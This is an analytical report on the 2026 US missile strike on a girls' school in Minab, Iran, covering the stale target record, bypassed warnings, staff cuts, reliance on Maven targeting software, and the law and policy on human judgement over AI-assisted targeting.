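The school building was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Erfan, citing Bloomberg, reports that by 2018 the building had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The IRGC navy still used other buildings on the block, and Just Security, an American law and policy site, describes its presence there as a lawful military target.

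The school was easy to find online, as Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* indicates, and it also appeared in Iranian business listings. It was one of more than 30 schools with the same name that served families close to the IRGC or other state institutions, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Some pupils were the children of officers at the base, and others were local children from the Baluch minority.

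An American intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to MIDB, the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the finding never reached the people who chose them. The Decoder takes this from a June Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its replacement is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office criticised the system in 2020. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

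The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the military used seven-year-old imagery. If so, the imagery dated from about 2019 and should have shown much the same playground as the 2018 image, so old pictures alone may not explain the mistake. A reviewer who starts from the label "naval facility" and looks for damage or new construction could easily overlook markings on the ground. According to Albergotti, people who did not compare newer images with older ones would have had little reason to doubt the label.

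The building had probably received little attention because it was not important enough. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees the database, had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea. When President Trump then made destroying Iran's navy one of the war's main aims, records that analysts had long neglected suddenly became a source of urgent targets.

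The no-strike list could have saved the school. But Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024, told the Associated Press that it was well known there that the list was out of date. The office was updating it until Defense Secretary Hegseth's cuts stopped the work. The school instead ended up on what a letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026) calls "the lists of verified targets".

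### The morning of 28 February

The strike happened on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. News reached the school that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9.40 a.m., and staff phoned parents to collect their children. State media announced at 10.15 that schools across the country would close. Many parents later said they had half an hour or less between the first notice and the strike.

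Accounts of the time of the attack differ by more than half an hour. The provincial governor put it at around 10.45, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Airwars (2026) quotes a teacher who was in the schoolyard when the first missile hit at about 11.16, and an Iranian newspaper that gives the time as 11.20. The teacher said a second missile followed less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said this second missile hit the prayer room, where staff had taken some pupils for safety.

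The missiles were Tomahawks, which ships and submarines fire from long range. An Associated Press analysis of satellite images found that at least five buildings in the compound were hit, which suggests a planned attack on the whole site. The school was on the target list, so the missile that hit it probably did not go astray. The Americans appear to have chosen the building in the belief that it was part of the base.

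Early death tolls came mainly from Iranian state media and were higher than later counts. CNN and other outlets repeated the early figures in different versions. The later counts came from the local prosecutor, a UN fact-finding mission whose findings EconoTimes reports, and Airwars, which matched names to families.

| Source | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, March | At least 175 | "Scores" |
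| Iranian state media, early total | 168 | CNN's version is 168 children and 14 adults |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April | 156, including a fetus | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, October | At least 157, all named | 123 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |

The lower figures are more reliable, partly because an Iranian official reduced the count despite having a political incentive to keep it high. The UN mission's totals match those of Airwars exactly, so the two may share sources. Airwars still allows for a toll as high as 168. Rescuers had to identify many of the dead by DNA, and the family of one boy, Makan Nasiri, recovered only a sweater and a shoe.

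### Warnings before the war

In July 2026 CNN reported that the military had been told its intelligence was old. According to three sources cited in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026), senior officials had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The targets went onto a strike list anyway, shortly before the war. According to The New Arab, the alerts were built into the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets.

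A second CNN article by Zachary Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that two of the sources said commanders had ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. They also said this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

If CNN's sources are right, the commanders believed that the target was lawful, but they had reason to doubt their information and went ahead without checking it. That would put Minab among the cases between innocent mistake and atrocity. It would not mean that anyone suspected the building was a school, because a message that a record is old does not show what the building is used for now.

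How reckless this was depends on how many targets carried the same warning, and the reports give no number. If 20 did, commanders could have set those aside for a week and still struck nearly all of the 1,000 targets on the first day. But old records were common. The Decoder reports that target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. If most of the targets had warnings, commanders could not have used them to tell which one mattered, and officers who had seen hundreds of harmless warnings may have stopped taking them seriously.

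A delay would still have allowed time to re-check all the targets. Fifty analysts working 12-hour shifts would need less than two days to check 1,000 targets at one hour each, or a little over eight days at five hours each. The United States and Israel started this war and could choose the date. They may have had strong reasons for surprise, but those reasons applied to the campaign as a whole and hardly at all to a building in Minab that would still have been there a week later.

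### Staff who expected Maven to find the error

In September, Bloomberg cited sources who said that the Maven software had taken the site from records that still listed it as an IRGC facility and had recommended it for attack on the first day. According to these sources, some people at Central Command had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Some had also expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do for Minab.

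Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, goes further than the officials did. They named over-reliance on AI as one of several failures, along with the old intelligence and the staff cuts. The Pentagon has not publicly blamed anyone. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This may well be an accurate description of what the company had agreed to supply. But the defence only works if the people using the product know how responsibilities are divided. Some of them evidently thought Maven was supposed to check for stale data, while Palantir thought the users were. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a similar danger, in which officers assume that the software has already cross-checked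 everything.

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building's use is military or civilian. It still cannot correct the official databases. The new features suggest that software could have done the check that some of the staff thought it was doing, though they don't prove that the lack of these features was a fault.

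The Bloomberg and CNN accounts are hard to reconcile. CNN's sources describe alerts that reached senior officials, while Bloomberg's describe staff who expected an alert from Maven that never came. Both could be true if the alerts appeared in a different system from the one the staff were using, or if commanders dismissed the warnings before the list reached the staff. The explanation affects whether a better alert could help. People who fail to check because no alert appears are making an error of omission, which a better alert might prevent. If commanders overrode an alert they had seen, they might have overridden a better one too.

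Bloomberg reported that no civilian-harm specialist had looked at the site. Under Hegseth's orders, the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten to one. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of these cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. Senators made a similar complaint about the cuts in a letter described by the Daily Herald.

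The database entry was already wrong when these offices had more people, and nobody had corrected it by 2024, so the cuts cannot explain how the error arose. But one person covering all of Central Command's region could not have examined 1,000 targets in a few days, whereas a team of ten might at least have looked at those next to towns. The cuts also ended work on the no-strike list, which was the most direct way to protect a school that the target database listed as a naval building.

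### The case for plain human error

The first detailed explanations, in March, gave software a much smaller role. The New York Times reported a preliminary finding that the United States was at fault and that the targeting had relied on outdated information from the DIA. Investigators had also examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were responsible. A week later Albergotti wrote that humans were to blame, because analysts had missed subtle changes in the satellite images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database.

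Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Software can take in far more information than a human staff, and a closer look at the imagery or an internet search could have revealed the school. The military had computer-vision tools that compare images pixel by pixel and were best able to detect a new wall, but reviewers would normally send them a target only after noticing something odd themselves.

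Later reporting has supported the first half of this argument. Every account begins with a bad record that people created and left uncorrected for years, including years before Maven became the military's main targeting platform. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs.

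The second half, that AI was therefore not to blame, is weaker. Several of Albergotti's sources described how the process normally works, so their account of reviews in the last 48 hours is not evidence that anyone reviewed the school properly. Albergotti also wrote before CNN reported the bypassed warnings and Bloomberg reported the staff's trust in Maven. A tool can contribute to an accident without producing the original error. If people check less because they think the software is checking, they will miss old mistakes they might once have caught.

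Maven may also have contributed to the strike by making such a long target list possible. A slower staff with fewer targets might not have reached a small naval compound on the first day. Shereshevsky sees this danger in software that removes the limits on how many targets a force can attack. But the navy was a priority, and the compound had probably been on Central Command's list for years. Without a record of the list before Maven ranked it, outsiders cannot tell whether the school would have been left off without it.

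### Which time was short

Nobody has reported who gave the final approval for the compound, how long that person took, or what was in the file. The reports contain much more detail about the earlier checks that could have caught the error.

| Check | When | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's finding | 2019 | Stayed in a tool with no link to the target database |
| Updates to the target database | Over several years | Staff reviewed the building several times but left the entry as it was |
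| No-strike list | Before the war | Out of date, and staff cuts had stopped work on it |
| Alerts about old intelligence | Shortly before the war | Commanders bypassed them |
| Vetting by the intelligence agencies | Before the war | Optional, and unclear whether anyone requested it |
| Review by civilian-harm specialists | Before the war | Did not happen |
| Maven | While staff prepared the list | Recommended the site and raised no alarm about its record |

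The compressed schedule that Bloomberg and CNN describe affected verification. Staff had only days to finalise a large and growing target list, and commanders skipped vetting, the step that would have taken longest. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to omit vetting before the first strikes of a new campaign. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had kept vetting optional to spare the agencies' limited capacity, but a building that had been on file for years could have been vetted before the busiest week.

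A slower final approval would probably have made little difference by itself. The file described the building as a naval facility inside an IRGC compound and came from a list of verified targets. As in the model of misleading evidence, another hour with the same file would probably have made the commander more certain. Several earlier reviews had left the entry unchanged, which also suggests that more time alone would not have helped.

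An hour could have helped if the commander had used it to ask how old the information was. It was years old and needed checking, so an honest answer could have led the commander to send the target back to the analysts. But if CNN's sources are right, senior commanders had already been told this and were unwilling to wait for an answer. More time would have helped only if it had made them willing to wait.

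The check need not have taken long. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets, to look at a recent image and search Persian-language maps and websites, would take 167 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 14 people. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could do the first pass by comparing the target list with services such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a human. Hard cases would take longer, since armed forces sometimes use buildings that look civilian, but ten minutes might have been enough to raise the question of whether this building was civilian.

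The right ten-minute check is easier to choose in hindsight. Before the strike, the staff had to verify many things, including coordinates, weapons and air defences, and nobody knew that the age of one record would matter most. But someone had known about the school in 2019, and in 2026 someone had warned about old records. The staff could have found the school with only time and an instruction to follow up that warning.

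The case is therefore weak evidence that AI left a commander too few seconds for moral deliberation. It counts more strongly against the hope that faster software will give people more time to check. If Bloomberg's account is right, Maven saved hours on the target lists, and the force used those hours to strike more targets sooner, when it could have used some of them for re-vetting. A commander weighing civilian harm at Minab would have started from an estimate for a naval base, so the proportionality judgement was wrong from the start.

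### What the United States has admitted

The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. In the first days Hegseth said that American forces never target civilians, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said they would not deliberately target a school, as CBS News reported. On 7 March Trump told reporters that the attack was "done by Iran", according to ProPublica. The following day, the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school.

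The military had evidence quite early that this was wrong. Cohen reports that the first two stages of its damage assessment, completed within a week, indicated that the United States had hit the school. Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, which is the closest any official has come to an admission on the record. Trump said in the summer that an error based on old intelligence was "possible", but also that he did not think it was "us" and that there might never be a conclusive report.

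An officer from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted a report to the command in April. A US official told CNN that the delay since then was due to failures going back years that needed further examination. Other sources said the Pentagon was trying to limit the damage. The Pentagon had not asked the DIA for the usual third stage of assessment, a full review of the intelligence, although the official said the inquiry was meant to replace that review. The year before, a similar DIA review had contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, and the agency's director had lost his job.

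DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, relays a Bloomberg report of 15 October that senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the findings until after the November elections. By 23 October there was still no release date, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published the report since. After the Kabul drone strike of 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened. The UN mission did not wait for the Pentagon's report on Minab, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack on the school was a war crime.

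The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is very likely, and nobody has reported otherwise, but we don't know what that person knew. The best evidence may be investigators' interviews with people involved in the strike. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews, while other commanders who could have learned from the mistake were still attacking targets in Iran.

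## What law and military doctrine require of the human decision

The people who prepared and approved the Minab strike had legal duties much older than targeting software. The main ones are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Since 2012, governments and international bodies have added standards for human judgement over weapons, and members of the US Congress have proposed more. These texts record commitments that officers may not keep, as the Israeli officer B.'s account of his 20-second checks suggests.

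### The duties in Article 57

Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations. It places more specific duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must not launch an attack that they expect to cause excessive harm. Where several targets would offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. An officer in Talbert's triage trap, whose screen shows a single highlighted building, cannot make that comparison.

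Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The treaty does not reserve this duty for commanders, and the Red Cross's commentary applies it mainly to the people carrying out the attack. A force therefore needs a way for people with doubts to reach someone who can stop the strike in time.

The treaty sets no percentage for how sure an attacker must be, but it requires an attacker who doubts whether a school or house has a military use to presume that it has none. Since a 2023 revision, the Pentagon's law of war manual has required commanders to presume that people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise. The crew of the Vincennes had presumed the opposite. Under Article 57, the duty to verify applies to each attack separately, so a list on which one name in ten is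 wrong does not automatically make every strike unlawful. But an officer who could feasibly have found out who was carrying a phone and did not try has breached that duty.

About 175 states are parties to the protocol, including Britain, Germany, Russia and China. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, so it did not bind any of them in the 2026 war. They were still bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow in the belief that the law requires them, which applies even to states that have not joined the treaty. In a 2005 study, the Red Cross concluded that the main duties in Article 57 had become custom, in civil wars as well as in wars between states. The United States has disputed the study's methods and some of its rules but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Blanchard and Bruun apply both the treaty and the customary rules to decision-support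 systems.

### How urgency lowers the standard

Britain and several other states declared, on ratifying the protocol, that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. An officer with 30 minutes before the launcher leaves the farmhouse can ask for a second sensor, and would probably breach the duty to verify by not asking. If there are only five minutes, the officer may only be able to watch the video again, and the law requires no more than that.

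Urgency can excuse a commander for knowing less about a target, but it can't excuse an attack the commander expects to do excessive harm, because the ban on excessive harm does not contain the word "feasible". If there is too little time to form an honest estimate, the safest reading is that the commander should hold fire, though a commander who believes a launcher is about to kill people might disagree.

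Courts judge commanders by what they could have known at the time. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted General Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because he had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. In 2003, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia added a more objective element by asking what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. A commander who ignores a warning that the records are old will find it hard to meet that test.

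Article 57 has no separate rule for a force that created its own deadline. The officer at the screen has to act in the circumstances that exist and may have had no part in creating them, which is a good reason for leniency towards that officer but not towards the planners. The duty to verify applies to planners too, and the relevant circumstances for them are those in which they made the plan. If a staff had four weeks and spent them adding hundreds of targets, more verification was feasible when it made that choice.

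A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor likewise wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence on targets. On this reading, a commander who gave five reviewers 100 files an hour may be at fault even if an officer who had three minutes for a file is not.

Elsewhere in international law, a state cannot plead necessity to excuse a breach if it helped to create the emergency. That rule does not carry over directly to armed conflict, because humanitarian law already allows for military necessity. The law also could not sensibly forbid all deadlines that forces create for themselves, since every surprise attack creates them and surprise may shorten a battle. The more useful test is whether haste brought a military advantage against the particular target. Haste could do so against a mobile launcher,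 but hardly against a fixed building.

Investigators do not always apply such a test. The German prosecutor largely accepted Colonel Klein's view of his deadline at Kunduz, and an investigator who accepts the deadline will see few precautions as feasible.

### Meaningful human control and appropriate judgement

Article 57 does not mention human control, because in 1977 nobody expected a machine to make the judgements it requires. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36, named after the protocol's rule on reviewing new weapons, called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. "Meaningful" was meant to rule out a person pressing a button without knowing what it will do. Richard Moyes of Article 36 and the researcher Heather Roff later listed what control needs: predictable technology, accurate information for the user, the ability to intervene in time, and someone to hold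 accountable.

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned the phrase into a theory with two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the whole system, including its human members, must respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people responsible for it. If the family comes out of the farmhouse and that is a reason to hold fire, it must be possible to stop the strike. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for the result.

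Neither condition requires a human decision at the moment of firing. An automatic missile-defence battery could satisfy both if it reliably fired only at missiles and its commander understood its limits, while a headquarters in which an officer signs every order could fail both. If an analyst discovers that a building is a school but records it where no targeting officer will look, the organisation has a reason to hold fire, but that reason does not affect the strike. Tracking then fails however long the commander has to decide. Tracing fails if the officer who signs wrongly believes that the software checks for old data, unless somebody else in the chain understands the system well enough. The theory therefore explains why extra time sometimes doesn't help. It is less useful as a rule, because no force can respond to every relevant fact and the two philosophers do not set a threshold.

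US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" lets the level vary with the weapon and the situation. Kahn (2025) defends this flexibility in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. She argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security and can add to the load on people under stress. F/A-18 pilots, for example, remain responsible for the aircraft during a catapult launch from a carrier but keep their hands off the control stick, because the computer sets the angle more safely than they can.

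The example works because launches are frequent and engineers can see at once whether the computer flew well. An officer deciding whether six civilian deaths would be excessive gets no such feedback, so nobody can show that a computer makes that judgement better. But Kahn's critics share her basic point that a person's presence guarantees very little.

Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that "appropriate levels" has never had a clear definition. Another weakness is that the directive's main requirement concerns design. As The Cove summarises it, engineers must design weapon systems to allow commanders and operators to exercise judgement. A system can meet that requirement even if an officer with 50 files in the queue has no time to do so. However, the directive also requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to act with "appropriate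 care", according to Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*.

### Whether the Pentagon's directive covers targeting software

The directive dates from 2012, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) confirmed in March that the January 2023 version was the latest. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the memorandum also set the directive's first fixed revision cycle, with a review every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

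A week after the memorandum, Democratic Senator Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth, worried that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or limit human judgement (Gallego, 2026). Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon and co-wrote the aircraft experiments, was less worried. He told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but that Congress could usefully put the central role of human decisions into law.

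Another objection is that the directive misses the software officers use most. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action for a commander. The wording mostly supports them. The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, and the semi-autonomous category includes weapons that find and rank targets for a human operator. It would therefore cover a missile launcher with built-in software for suggesting targets, but probably not Maven, which runs in a headquarters and is not itself a weapon.

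A lawyer could argue that Maven becomes part of a weapon system when it passes a fire order to the artillery. People who want to regulate such software do not seem to rely on this argument. CSIS favours treating the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which it says would require a new definition. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute said that extending the directive to mission planning would be a "big change". Rosen and Anderson-Samways are therefore right about the directive's special reviews and design rules, though there is some doubt where software connects directly to weapons. The law of war still applies to every strike that Maven recommends.

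They want the Pentagon to require careful human review of each AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. This would indirectly limit the number of strikes. With four stages and five minutes per review, 1,000 targets would need 333 hours of work, or 28 people each working a 12-hour shift. If a ten-second review counted as careful, four people could finish in under three hours.

### British, NATO and international standards

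| Text | Standard for the person | Legal force | Covers decision-support software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Pentagon policy | Only as part of a weapon system |
| British defence policy | "Appropriate human oversight" | Ministry policy | Yes |
| NATO principles | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Political commitment | Yes |
| 2023 Political Declaration | Appropriate care, with trained users | Voluntary | Yes |
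| UN draft on autonomous weapons | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | None yet | Not if a person intervenes |

The British and NATO phrases come from The Cove's comparison. A wider British policy also uses "meaningful human control", to be achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement", so it combines the campaigners' term with the more flexible one. The British and NATO texts cover military AI in general, which is an advantage over the American directive. The 2023 Political Declaration, an American initiative that dozens of states have endorsed, is equally broad. It calls on states to train the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. Such training does little for an officer who understands the software perfectly but has only a minute to check its output.

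The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's group of experts on autonomous weapons worked for years on a draft that its members call the rolling text. The December 2025 version, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), contains the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes the law of war, drew attention to four measures in the summer 2026 draft that would give practical guidance on how to exercise this judgement and control. That draft would also prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects a user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

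In a United Nations transcript, the chair tells delegates that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Consensus required compromise. During the drafting, the chair moved the phrase about human judgement from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey states that references to control and judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct human control. If the phrase neither restates existing law nor adds to it, its legal effect is hard to identify.

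On 21 November the convention's parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. They left open whether it would be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

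Even a strong agreement on autonomous weapons might not cover Maven or Lavender. A 2024 draft defined an autonomous weapon as one that engages a target without intervention by a human user, and an officer who approves a strike intervenes. Blanchard and Bruun warn that decision-support software can effectively become an autonomous weapon if the operator passively approves its recommendations. Negotiators would have to decide whether such an approval counts as intervention. Decision support comes up in separate, informal UN exchanges on military AI, for which Human Rights Watch wrote its June 2026 briefing. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that states consider a dedicated process, though they also see a case for adding the software to the existing talks or treating it like any other tool.

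### Can software displace legal judgement?

Dorsey and Bo argue that the focus on autonomous weapons has made decision-support systems look harmless. Policymakers assume that the person who takes the final decision will correct the software's mistakes. But the reported Israeli systems already help to identify, select and nominate targets, and these steps involve legal judgements, such as applying the rule of distinction to decide whether a man is a militant. If the software makes errors, and officers have little time and tend to trust it, their final approval may involve hardly any legal judgement.

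*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) extends the argument to casualty estimates. Proportionality compares things that have no common unit, such as children's lives and the loss of a launcher, so a commander has to reason about it in words. A fast system that produces thousands of estimates may tempt a staff to rely on the numbers instead. Dorsey's example is the casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths that guides decisions on a strike. A cut-off adds a review if a high estimate means that a more senior officer must consider the strike, but it takes the place of review if a low estimate means that nobody weighs the strike at all, as Abraham's sources described in Gaza. Dorsey accepts that the same kind of software can help to protect civilians.

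The usual reply is that people still decide and that existing law is enough. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the people who use an AI tool, and their commanders, are accountable for whether its use is lawful. The official also said Directive 3000.09 keeps a human operator in the loop, but the directive has no such general requirement, which is partly why Kahn defends it. Reuters reported in March 2026 that Russia and the United States had also argued in the UN talks that existing law is enough.

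This reply gives a strong account of who is responsible. An officer who approves a strike without making a feasible check breaches Article 57, whether a person or a machine proposed the target. In the Israeli experiments with a replica system, participants trusted AI less than human analysts, which is also evidence against the idea that officers inevitably surrender their judgement. But Dorsey and Bo ask whether the officer exercised judgement, and a signature is poor evidence of that. CNN notes that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the kill chain they may use AI.

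Responsibility must also have consequences if it is to change how officers behave. "Feasible" and "reasonable" are standards that somebody applies afterwards, using records that the armed force usually holds. Supporters of existing law could strengthen their argument by pointing to an officer whom a military punished for approving an AI recommendation without checking it, but no such case seems to be on the public record from Gaza or Iran. Dorsey and Bo rely on press reports of how Israeli officers worked, so their account of displaced judgement in Gaza is no more reliable than those reports.

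### Congress and AI targeting

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that cannot pass legislation, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics centre. None was a serving commander or represented a company that makes the software.

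By then, committees in both chambers had put rules on AI into their drafts of the annual defence bill. The House draft would have the Pentagon write or revise its own guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions on the use of force. It names target development and engagement recommendation, so the guidelines would cover Maven.

The Senate draft would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", Liang reports. This is stronger than the directive's requirement because it covers what people do as well as what the design allows. NOTUS points out that the draft does not explain what the judgement would involve. The draft would also require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a register of failures and near misses. Accident inquiries usually lack information on near misses, so the register could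 show how often a hurried staff makes an error that does not lead to an accident. A separate provision would require the Pentagon to assess whether using AI erodes essential military skills, a worry Ringquist and Thompson share.

Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, wanted to write the 2023 directive into law so that the Pentagon could not loosen it on its own (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The Senate committee took up large parts of a bill he had co-sponsored.

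The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, is more detailed. It would cover weapon systems that use AI to generate, rank or recommend targets, which again leaves room for dispute about software that is not part of a weapon. For each engagement "or class of engagements", a designated commander would be accountable and would have to exercise ultimate judgement over the use of force. The bill defines this commander as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the system. In a large campaign, that could be a general who never reviews the individual targets, and one decision about a class of targets could cover hundreds of strikes. The bill makes clear who is accountable, but it may assign the legal duty to judge to someone far removed from the person who looks at the target.

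Its record-keeping rules may be more useful. The Pentagon would have to keep data on target selection, decision logic and human operators' actions in enough detail for later review. If the data included when an officer opened a file and when they approved it, investigators would have the log that is missing from Gaza and Minab.

### Minimum times and maximum workloads

None of these laws, policies, drafts or bills appears to set a minimum time for reviewing a target or a maximum number of targets per reviewer. They rely on words such as "feasible", "appropriate" and "careful". A 2016 American manual on target development likewise warns against failures of "due diligence", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*. Human Rights Watch comes closest to a workload limit with its condition that speed and scale stay within what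 users can mentally handle, but gives no number.

US law limits the pace of similar work. A laboratory technician who screens cervical smears by eye may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours and must take at least eight hours to do so, which allows nearly five minutes per slide. Congress called for a limit in 1988, after reports that overworked technicians were missing cancers. Like a target reviewer, the technician looks through many images in which serious errors are rare. If 20 people made the 1,000 decisions an hour that the US Army hopes for, each would work at four times the technician's maximum rate.

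Armed forces have good reasons to resist a universal minimum review time. A Patriot crew facing a real missile cannot wait five minutes, and an enemy who knew the rule could exploit it. These reasons hardly apply to a fixed building on a list that staff prepared in advance. A harder problem is that an officer could wait out the five minutes and then approve a target file unread, whereas a slide comes with a diagnosis that a second technician can check.

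Article 57 could also limit workload without a new numerical rule. If five people cannot properly verify 100 targets an hour, and the force could feasibly add reviewers or postpone some strikes, its duty to do everything feasible to verify targets already requires it to do one or the other.

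## Ways to protect time for judgement

A minimum review time does not ensure that anyone reads the file, but other measures are meant to get people to use the time they have. One is cognitive forcing, in which designers change the screen so that users must think before they can accept a recommendation. The idea came from medicine and aviation, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), and its forms include checklists and pauses in which a doctor has to name another possible diagnosis. Commanders can also change how many files each reviewer receives, which people may approve a strike, and what happens to those who refuse.

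Researchers have tested the screens in randomised experiments, mostly with civilians doing harmless tasks. Armed forces have used several of the organisational measures in real wars, but hardly anyone has measured the effects.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who see a recommendation first tend to start from it and adjust too little, a habit psychologists call anchoring. One remedy is to hide the recommendation until the user has answered. In the farmhouse example, the officer would watch the raw video, enter "launcher", "truck" or "unsure", and only then see the software's label.

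Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other forms of cognitive forcing on 199 people online. For each photographed meal, participants chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI advised them and misread a quarter of the meals. On some screens, the advice and an explanation appeared immediately. On others, participants had to decide first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it. When the advice was wrong, participants followed it 64 percent of the time with an explanation alone and 48 percent with cognitive forcing. The three forms worked about equally well.

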